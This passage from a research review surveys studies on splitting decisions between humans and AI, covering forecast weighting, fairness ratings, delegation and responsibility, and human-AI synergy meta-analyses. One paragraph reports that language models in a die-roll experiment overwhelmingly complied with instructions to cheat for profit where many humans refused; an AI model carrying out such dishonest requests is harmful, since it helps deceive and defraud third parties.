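That defence supports using the levels to put conditions in order, but the levels don't convert to percentages. A researcher who wants an 80/20 split has to turn to studies that defined the share as a number.

### Half model, half manager

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings. The combined forecast was more accurate than either the manager's or the model's in all five. Its R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single source. This was a gain of 16 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. The researchers tested the forecasts on data they had not used to fit them (cross-validation).

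Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of thumb, "50% model + 50% manager". Equal weights can beat both sources because errors partly cancel. Suppose neither source is systematically too high or too low. Let *s* and *t* be the standard deviations of the manager's and the model's errors, and *r* the correlation between those errors. The variance of the average's error is then:

(*s*² + *t*² + 2*rst*) / 4

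If the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 12 units and the model's 10, and the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their equally weighted average is (144 + 100) / 4 = 61, which gives a standard deviation of 7.8 units. The average is therefore more accurate than the model alone, even though half of it comes from the less accurate manager. Giving the manager 80 percent of the weight would result in a standard deviation of 9.8, only slightly better than the model's.

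The benefit disappears if the two sources make the same mistakes. In this example, equal weights stop helping once the correlation between the errors exceeds 0.65. Equal weights also fail if one source is much worse than the other. With uncorrelated errors, the average is less accurate than the model alone if the standard deviation of the manager's errors is more than about 1.7 times that of the model's.

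*Managerial Judgment and Forecast Combination* places Blattberg and Hoch's work among methods that weight each forecast and add the results. People can also contribute by adjusting a model's output. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that such adjustments improved economic forecasts more often than not, with significant exceptions. This earlier work doesn't guarantee that combining human and AI decisions helps today. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

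### Blended control

Engineers apply the same arithmetic to vehicles and robots. In blended control, a computer mixes the operator's command with its own before anything moves:

*u* = *a* × human input + (1 − *a*) × machine input

Here *u* is the command the vehicle receives and *a* is the human share. If *a* is 0.8 and the driver steers 10 degrees to the left while the machine steers straight ahead, the wheels turn 8 degrees to the left.

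de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, trace the underlying distinction to Sheridan and Verplank. In shared control, human and computer work on the same task at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns. Blended control is one form of sharing. In another, haptic shared control, the machine applies forces to the steering wheel, and the driver can feel them and push back. The wheel stays directly connected to the car's direction, so no formula fixes the driver's share.

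Literally dividing control between a driver and a machine causes two problems that don't arise with forecasts. First, the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the driver swerves 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the machine swerves 10 degrees right, averaging them with equal weights sends the car straight into it. Second, drivers can see the result and compensate. With *a* at 0.8 and the machine steering straight ahead, a driver who wants the wheels to turn 10 degrees can steer 12.5 degrees, and so fully determine the outcome with an assigned share of only 80 percent.

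Evidence on whether sharing control works better than trading it is scarce. De Winter and colleagues mention a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, which is traded control, but they found only a few studies that compared the two directly. They disagreed among themselves about which would make roads safer, and compromised on the view that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones. They based this view more on argument than on direct comparison.

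## How do people judge decisions as the human share changes?

A bank's managers may refuse to use the most accurate way of dividing decisions between its officers and an AI, or its customers may think it unfair. Researchers have studied these reactions by asking people how much weight a machine should have and having them rate procedures in which the human does more or less.

### The 70 percent plateau

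Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, carried out five studies with a total of 1,025 managers. Acceptance of shared decisions rose with the human's weight until humans had about 70 percent and machines about 30 percent. The curve then levelled off, so a larger human share no longer made decisions more acceptable. Behind this average were four groups:

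| Proportion of managers | Preferred arrangement |
|---|---|
| About 5% | The machine has the upper hand |
| About 15% | Human and machine are equal partners |
| About 50% | The human has the upper hand |
| About 30% | The human has complete control |

With groups this different, the average could stay level between 70 and 100 percent human even if every manager preferred one to the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going from 70 to 100 percent raises acceptance by 1.5 points among managers who want complete control, but lowers it by 0.6 points among those who want the human to have the upper hand, by 0.8 among those who want equal partners, and by 0.6 among those who favour the machine. Weighted by the size of each group, the changes are +0.45, −0.30, −0.12 and −0.03, which add up to zero. A company that chose 70 percent because the average levels off there would still disappoint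 the 30 percent of managers who want complete control.

The 70 percent figure also doesn't specify a procedure, and the plateau means something different under each reading. If managers were thinking of votes, acceptance should jump when the human gains a majority and then stay level. If they were thinking of an average, the plateau suggests that a 30 percent weight for the machine no longer bothered them. If they were thinking of routing, it suggests they didn't mind the machine deciding three cases in ten by itself, which is a much bolder conclusion. The result is good evidence that most managers want humans to predominate, but it doesn't show which arrangement they would accept.

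*Trust and AI weight* adapted the scenario from these studies and spelled out the procedure. Its participants, MBA students in southern China, read that the final score would be a weighted average of the manager's and the AI's scores, with a worked example that gave each 50 percent of the decision-making power. They then moved a slider to show how much weight they would expect the AI to have. The average was 41.7 percent for recruitment (111 participants) and 48.6 percent for performance evaluation (210 participants), both well above the 30 percent in the earlier studies.

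People may give an AI more weight once they know exactly what that weight does. But the 50/50 example could have pulled answers towards 50, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. The two sets of studies also took place years apart, and around four in ten of the MBA students were not managers. A researcher could test for anchoring by showing some participants an 80/20 example and others a 20/80 one.

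Answers varied widely between individuals, with standard deviations of 16 and 21 percentage points. People who trusted AI more gave it more weight, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.56, so trust accounted for about 30 percent of the variation. The researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it, so it is unclear whether raising someone's trust would change the share they choose. Managers gave the AI slightly more weight than other participants did, though one would expect them to give it less if they were guarding their authority.

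*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies of UK respondents. They wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself. They thought AI contributed more to the quality of results than to representing people's views or running the process properly. They also thought it was better suited to less ideologically charged decisions.

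A preference for advice is hard to express as a percentage, because an adviser has no formal share of the decision but can still have a large influence on it, as in the SCHUFA case.

### Four procedures in three public services

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to rate procedures instead of choosing a percentage. They recruited 1,598 participants in the United States through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one of four procedures:

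- *Human alone.* An official analyses the case material in depth and decides.
- *High involvement.* An algorithm analyses the material and presents its assessment. The official always carries out an in-depth analysis as well, and then decides.
- *Low involvement.* The algorithm analyses the material, and the decision is "usually" based on its assessment alone. The official "sometimes" carries out a separate analysis and keeps the final say.
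- *Machine alone.* The algorithm analyses the material and decides, and the official can't override it.

Participants saw their procedure applied to three public services, in random order. Police had to decide whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons, a school board had to admit students, and an immigration officer had to match refugees with places where they were likely to find work. The descriptions didn't give the outcome of any particular case, so participants could judge only the procedure. They rated its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

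| Average fairness | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| High involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

High human involvement ranked first in every service, and the algorithm alone ranked last. The managers' acceptance curve levelled off as decisions became almost entirely human, whereas here the average fell from 5.20 to 4.89 when the algorithm was removed. The peak can't be matched to an exact human share, however, because "usually" and "sometimes" don't convert into percentages.

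The differences in perceived fairness were modest. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.55 points, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did in a sensitivity analysis, people rated decisions with high human involvement 0.20 standard deviations above those made by a human alone and 0.36 above those made by a machine alone. Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The small gap between decisions made by a human alone and those with low human involvement was not statistically significant, but that by itself does not show that people find the two equally fair.

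The drop from low involvement to the machine alone is also hard to attribute to the smaller human share. Under low involvement, the official could still reverse any decision, even if that rarely happened. In the machine-alone condition, the official had no part in the analysis and could not override the decision. Participants may have objected more to the loss of that power than to the reduction in human work.

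### Does expected accuracy explain the ratings?

Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure's predictions to be, on a scale from 1 to 7. High involvement averaged 5.20, low involvement 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the machine alone 4.83. The difference between the human alone and the machine alone was not significant.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. The indirect effect is the procedure's effect on expected accuracy multiplied by the effect of expected accuracy on fairness. High involvement raised expected accuracy by 0.30 points compared with the human alone. If each extra point of expected accuracy added 0.7 points of fairness (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21, or about two thirds of the 0.31-point difference in fairness.

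Expected accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the advantage that shared decisions with high human involvement had over decisions made by a human alone. When the researchers held expected accuracy constant, the remaining advantage was only marginally significant, but the disadvantage of the machine alone barely changed. People therefore seem to like the combination largely because they expect it to be right more often, but to dislike full automation for some other reason.

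*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* provides further evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Respondents chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers whose performance figures came from the same distributions, yet they chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in a crime scenario and 4.3 points in a loans scenario. The preference is slight, since the loans gap means roughly 52 choices in 100 for the human and 48 for the algorithm.

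Participants rated fairness first and accuracy immediately afterwards, which weakens the mediation result. Someone who already liked a procedure may have rated it as accurate for that reason, in which case the influence runs the other way. Telling participants how accurate each procedure is, and randomly varying that figure, would be a stronger test.

### One analysis or two

High involvement also differs from the human alone because every case receives two in-depth analyses, one by the algorithm and one by the official. With the human or the machine alone, each case receives one, and under low involvement only some receive two. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that high involvement brings "no real substitution" of human work by the algorithm.

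If participants didn't care about the human share and simply thought two analyses better than one, they would rate high involvement highest, low involvement next, and the human alone and the machine alone equally low. The average ratings for policing follow this pattern, at 5.02, 4.74, 4.51 and 4.50, and the ratings of expected accuracy come in the same order. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the low score for human police officers may reflect lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and their data fit either explanation.

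The thoroughness explanation fits the school admissions scenario less well. Decisions made by humans alone scored significantly higher there than decisions with low human involvement, although they included fewer analyses. But a board made the human decisions, and participants may have regarded several people's judgment as thorough in itself.

Adding a condition in which a second official replaces the algorithm could help to separate the explanations. Each case would still receive two analyses, but humans would make the whole decision. If people rated this condition as highly as high involvement, the second analysis would be what they valued. Which explanation is right matters to a bank that plans to save money by giving 20 percent of the work to an AI, because its officers would do less than before, whereas the officials in the high-involvement condition did everything they would have done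 alone.

### Shares stated as percentages

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment on systems for issuing permits. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature changes an option's chance of being chosen. The 2,143 UK respondents compared pairs of systems in which an algorithm made 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the decision. The systems also differed in accuracy, cost, transparency, the right to appeal and other features.

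All respondents judged systems for work visas, then systems for one of two kinds of parking permit, assigned at random. Permits based on location left the local government little discretion, while permits based on need and caring responsibilities left it a lot. The table shows how many percentage points each level of human involvement added to a system's chance of being chosen, compared with no human involvement.

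| Human involvement | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

More human involvement made a system more popular for visas and, more weakly, for location-based parking permits. For parking permits based on need, Horvath and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred to cap human involvement at 25 percent. The 4-point estimate behind this apparent exception is significant only at the 10 percent level, and about one of the table's nine estimates would be expected to reach that level by chance even if the human share had no effect. Only the visa result at 75 percent human involvement meets the usual 5 percent threshold.

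Other features mattered much more than the human share. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 percent made a system 11 to 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and removing the right to appeal made it 9 to 12 points less likely. The human share had even less effect when respondents rated how fair each system was. A government that wants public acceptance would probably gain more from an accurate algorithm and an appeals process than from raising the human share from 50 to 75 percent.

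It is also unclear how literally respondents took the percentages. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 percent did not have a significantly different effect when it made a quarter of the decision than when it made all of it, for any of the permits, although accuracy should matter less when the algorithm contributes less. Respondents may have read "25%" as a loose sign of how much people were involved, and judged accuracy separately.

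The wording adds to the doubt, because even at zero human involvement, respondents read that an administrator "processes the application" while the algorithm makes 100 percent of the decision. The experiment also had no fully human system, so it can't show whether acceptance would keep rising, level off or fall between 75 and 100 percent human.

As with the managers, people differed in ways the average does not show. Respondents who preferred personal contact to apps chose a visa system 47 percent of the time when it had no human involvement and 54 percent of the time when the human share was 75 percent. Horvath and colleagues report that the human share did not influence the choices of respondents who readily adopt technology.

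### Where the curves agree and where context changes them

The studies agree most closely that people generally judge a fully automated decision less favourably than one in which a human plays a substantial part. Judgements become more favourable as the human share rises, and most of this change seems to come before the share reaches 100 percent, although the evidence for this is weaker because few studies tested several shares along with a fully human decision.

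Kares, König and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, found the same pattern for trust. Participants imagined managing a company's human resources and received a shortlist from an employee, an automated system or a "cooperation" between the two. The shortlist was for job applicants in the first experiment (170 people) and for bonus payments in the second (154 people). When the shortlist was gender-balanced, participants trusted the automated system less than the employee, by 0.72 points on a five-point scale for applicants and 0.55 for bonuses. Their trust in the cooperation was within 0.1 points of their trust in the employee in both experiments.

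The word "cooperation" did not specify how the work was divided, so this result cannot be placed at a definite point on a response curve. Both samples were also smaller than the planned 191 people. In the first experiment, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the cooperation and the employee ran from −0.46 to +0.48 points, which is wide enough to include a sizeable advantage for either.

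Lower trust did not lead people to reject more shortlists. For job applicants, participants accepted 64.5 percent of shortlists from the employee, 61.3 percent from the system and 63.3 percent from the two working together, and these differences were not significant.

The preference for humans can reverse when people choose help with their own decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants knew that human and algorithmic recommendations were equally accurate, and 66 percent of those who had to delegate the whole decision chose the algorithm over another person. Allowing participants to adjust the recommendation raised the algorithm's uptake by another 7 percentage points, so they still valued a human share in the decision when it was their own.

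Context also affects how people judge decisions made by humans alone more than those made by machines alone. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, the machine-alone averages for the three services differ by at most 0.21 points, while the human-alone averages differ by up to 0.64. The apparent benefit of adding an algorithm therefore depends heavily on what people think of the officials who would otherwise decide alone. It was 0.51 points in policing but only 0.14 in school admissions, which was not significant.

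Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, argue that fairness perceptions are hard to measure because researchers have to separate a system's context from its design. They varied both in a large vignette experiment. The context includes who the human decision-maker is. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people about algorithmic policy enforcement and then tested three characteristics with 223 participants: the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile changed how able, well-meaning and principled the decision-maker seemed, and it affected fairness ratings through perceived ability and integrity. Two banks with the same 80/20 split could therefore receive different fairness ratings because customers think more highly of one bank's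 officers.

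## Do people decide differently when a machine shares the decision?

The calculations for the invented bank assumed that its loan officers decide 80 percent of applications correctly however much the AI does. On that assumption, routing a random 20 percent of applications to the AI, which is right 90 percent of the time, gave 82 percent correct decisions. But real officers may take less care when a machine shares the work. If their accuracy fell to 75 percent, the total would be 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 78 percent, which is worse than the 80 percent expected with no AI, even though the assigned share is still 80/20.

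### Sharing a selfish choice

Economists often study selfishness with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money with a recipient who has no say. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used a version with only two options:

| Option | Each dictator gets | The recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| A (selfish) | €12 | €2 |
| B (equal) | €10 | €10 |

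In the first condition, a dictator decided alone. In the second, two human dictators chose separately, and A took effect only if both picked it. The third had the same rule, but a computer chose in place of the second dictator. The computer picked A as often as a randomly selected dictator from an earlier session with two humans, and participants knew this. Another participant received the second dictator's money without making a choice, so a selfish outcome benefited two people in both shared conditions. The experiment had 399 participants, mostly students, and about 60 made choices in each condition.

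Sharing the decision makes a selfish choice less likely to take effect, but the recipient still loses €4 for every €1 the dictator gains. A dictator who decides alone and picks A gains €2 and costs the recipient €8. If a partner picks A half the time, the same choice gains the dictator €1 on average and costs the recipient €4. A dictator who weighed only these two payoffs would choose the same way in every condition, but one looking for an excuse could reason that the partner shares the blame or gains too.

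Dictators chose the selfish option least often when they decided alone, more often with a computer and most often with another human, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With about 60 dictators per condition, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 25 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In an earlier experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 26 percent of dictators chose selfishly when alone and 65 percent did when two human dictators had to agree. Kirchkamp and Strobel's own data suggest that sharing a decision has a smaller effect than that, but a moderate difference between human and machine partners remains possible.

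Before learning the outcome, dictators rated from 0 to 100 how responsible and guilty they would feel if A took effect, and how responsible they felt for the other players' payoffs. The table shows the differences between conditions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Alone, compared with a human partner | Computer partner, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) |
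| Responsibility for the second dictator's payoff | Not applicable | +18.7 (6.6 to 30.8) |
| Guilt | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

People felt less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision with another human than when they decided alone, and about equally responsible whether the partner was a human or a computer. Without the human-partner condition, a researcher might have attributed the drop to the machine rather than to sharing the decision. Dictators also held the computer about 15 points less responsible than they held a human partner, but they didn't hold themselves more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have been assigned to no one.

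The abstract of a 2017 conference paper by Strobel and Kirchkamp, *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the 2018 abstract and that of the journal article of the same title (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reported none. This may be because, as the table shows, a machine partner clearly affected one measure of responsibility but hardly affected another. In all versions, the effect on choices was small and not significant. A researcher who measures responsibility in several ways should name the main measure before collecting data.

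### Is the change gradual?

Kirchkamp and Strobel compared sharing a decision with not sharing it, but did not vary the size of the share. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, came closer to measuring a response curve by varying how much of an AI's training data came from one person. In their experiment, 127 dictators each made 30 choices between a more selfish and a more generous division of money. One of these choices, drawn at random, determined half of the earnings. An AI trained on the data then made a 31st choice, which determined the other half.

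| Dictator's share of the training data | Whose money the AI divided | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The dictator's own pair | 66.0% |
| 50% | The dictator's own pair and another | 80.1% |
| 1% | The dictator's own pair | 80.3% |
| 100% | Another pair only | 68.5% |

Selfishness rose by 14 points when the person's share fell from 100 to 50 percent, then stayed level at smaller shares. This resembles the "jump" pattern described earlier, in which any involvement by another party has the full effect. But the groups had only about 30 dictators each, and the 95 percent interval for the difference between a 50 percent and a 1 percent share runs from roughly −9 to +9 points. The experiment also had no condition between 50 and 100 percent, so it can't show whether someone with an 80 percent share would behave like a sole decision-maker.

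Dictators who barely influence the AI also have less future money at stake in each choice, and this alone might change their behaviour. The last condition in the table tests this explanation. Dictators in that condition had full responsibility for the AI's decision but none of their own money at stake in it, and they were about as generous as those in the first condition. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more than incentives. That seems the better reading, although with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest effect of incentives.

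The rest of the training data came from other people, so this experiment reduced one person's influence by having an AI combine that person's choices with those of many others. An officer who shares decisions with a credit-scoring system may react differently, because the system's contribution doesn't come from identifiable colleagues.

### Handing over the decision

Delegation experiments let people choose how much of a decision to give the machine, usually all or nothing. People might delegate to avoid blame, and Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether that works in *Hiding Behind Machines*. Their 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. For some, the delegate was another participant. For others, it was an algorithm that made as many errors as the people in the room. The person affected could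 raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set the amount in advance for each possible outcome.

Participants gave similar rewards for good outcomes, whoever produced them. When the outcome was bad, participants in the algorithm condition gave an average of €0.85 to people who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to people who had delegated (p = 0.041). When the delegate was a human, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, which did not differ significantly.

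The experiment gives some evidence that delegating to a machine reduces punishment, but only weak evidence that it does so more than delegating to a person. That comparison requires a separate test of whether the €0.44 gap is reliably larger than the €0.10 gap. Working back from the published p-values gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that test.

Participants didn't seem to exploit this leniency. Of those who could delegate to an algorithm, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a human, and the difference was not significant. In both groups, people who thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles delegated more often.

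Later and much larger experiments found a gap of almost the same size, and it was statistically significant. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, report two experiments with 5,639 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants could choose between two real donations themselves or delegate the choice. The options were $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, and the researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten. In the first experiment, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7 percent when it was another participant. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 percent. If the true gap in the puzzle experiment was also ten points, that experiment, with 149 participants, had only about a one-in-four chance of finding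 a significant difference.

The second experiment also varied whether the decision was real or hypothetical:

| Participants who delegated | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| To another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Hüholt and Szech argue that people use AI to escape responsibility, and persuade themselves that it is capable enough to justify doing so. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random, so existing attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the pattern, but the effect is small.

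The reasons people gave fit this account less well. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would decide better, and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 percent gave the first reason and 44 percent the second. These answers may be sincere, or people may find it easier to admit to trusting a machine's judgment than to avoiding a hard choice.

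A person can involve a machine without giving up the whole decision. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although using it made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent used it, and they gave significantly less than those who did not. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, the two groups may have differed from the start. But people with more concern for others were more likely to involve it, which makes it harder to argue that the difference arose because the AI attracted selfish people. A control condition replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as a responsible agent.

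*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect, with more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents. In a collective-risk game, group members risk losing their money unless they jointly contribute enough, so contributing can also protect the contributor, whereas generosity in a dictator game only costs the dictator money. A machine's effect on selfishness may therefore depend on what the person stands to gain from being generous.

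### Vaguer instructions, more cheating

The largest changes in behaviour came from an experiment that varied how precisely people had to instruct a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls, paying 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

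| How the person took part | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a dataset to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A person who writes a rule such as "report a six whenever the die shows a one" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Köbis and colleagues suggest that leaving out the details makes cheating easier on the conscience, and the order of the results fits their explanation. Vaguer instructions also give the machine a larger share of the decision, because it settles more of what happens.

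However, the percentages are less comparable than they look. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest 14 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. Picking one of the three datasets at random would have given 33 percent. The 80-point fall therefore probably overstates how much honesty changed. The scoring does not explain the whole effect, though, because the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported die rolls.

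In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both human and machine agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more from machines. How vague an interface lets people be therefore seems to matter more than whether the agent is human. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned money by complying, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied.

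Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have replaced, so their compliance rates are not a guide to current models. The results on what people request should stay relevant for longer, since the first two experiments didn't use language models.

### Less effort beside a better machine

A machine can also change how hard people work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or make the effort to check the candidate properly, which always reveals the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If the AI's advice leaves the recruiter 70 percent sure, following it is worth only 0.7, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 90 percent sure, following it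 is worth 0.9, so the recruiter stops checking and accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent.

Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate was good enough at maths to interview. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, which included the candidates' real test scores. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always, and they knew which. They first judged four applications unaided, then practised on eight more with feedback. The main results come from the remaining 32.

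Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent more time and effort on the applications and followed the recommendations less automatically than those with the 85 percent AI. They were also more accurate, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. All recruiters formally made the final decision, so their assigned share was the same in every condition, but their exercised share shrank as the AI improved.

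How much this cost is less clear. From the paper's regression results, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the following accuracy:

| Condition | Recruiters' accuracy | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

The two AI groups differ by only one point. The difference was clearer on a second measure of accuracy, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but even that result was only just significant. Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. To end up at 74.4 percent, they must have overruled it in at least one case in ten, so by that standard they relied on it too little.

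These objections don't rule out the loss of effort, but they limit the conclusions it supports. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but unaided recruiters in the experiment were right less than three quarters of the time. Less human effort does more damage when the person has information the machine lacks, such as that an applicant has tailored a résumé to get past the software. The AIs were also specialised predictors that software engineers had built for an earlier experiment, not today's general-purpose models.

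The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy they stated. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects the wording mattered more than the numbers. An experiment that used the same wording for both AIs and changed only the percentage could settle this.

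### Why small adjustments matter

In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, people had the opposite problem and avoided a model that could have helped them. Letting them move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles raised the proportion who chose the model from 47 to 68 percent. They can hardly have wanted such a small adjustment for its accuracy. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and moving every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would have reduced the error only to about 15.5.

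Limits of 5 and 10 percentiles raised the figure only to 71 percent. A wider limit should have appealed more to people who mainly wanted to correct the model's mistakes, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the forecast and cared little about how much. Being able to change the forecasts that looked most obviously wrong may also have made the rest easier to accept. Participants who could adjust the model performed better because more of them used it, even though the adjustments they were allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

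The size of this effect varies with the alternative to the algorithm. It was only 7 percentage points in the later *Putting a human in the loop*, where the alternative was another person rather than the participant's own forecast.

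## Are mixed decisions better than those of humans or AI alone?

People who share a decision with a machine may take less care or use good advice badly, but they may still decide better than they would alone. Whether the result counts as an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the invented bank's officers are right 80 percent of the time alone and 86 percent of the time when they see recommendations from an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. This is augmentation, which means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy requires the combination to do better than either the human or the AI alone, and here the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes.

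### Better than people, worse than the better party

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone (Hedges' g = 0.53). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of those without it.

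An experiment can test for synergy only if it includes a condition in which the AI decides alone. Just 171 of the effect sizes, about 9 percent, came from such experiments. In those, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

The same team had found this pattern in an earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The two collections share almost no studies.

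| | 2026 analysis | 2024 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Generative only | Mostly not generative |
| Gain over the human alone | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 1,955 | 370 |
| Result against the better party alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 171 | 370 |

The gain over humans in the 2026 analysis may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The loss against the better party shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that measured it, but remained statistically significant. Comparing a combination with whichever party scored higher is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck tends to inflate the higher score. If the two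 parties are equally good and each average comes from 100 people or runs, luck raises the higher score by only about 0.06 standard deviations, far too little to explain the loss.

AI agents searched for the 2026 studies, screened them and extracted the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions made after reading the full papers, and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. A bigger limitation is that results varied widely. About 93 percent of the variation in each comparison reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average predicts well what would happen at a particular bank or hospital.

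### Who is stronger alone

Much of that variation in the 2024 data depended on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when the humans were better (g = 0.46), but it fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks:

| Correct answers | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
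|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

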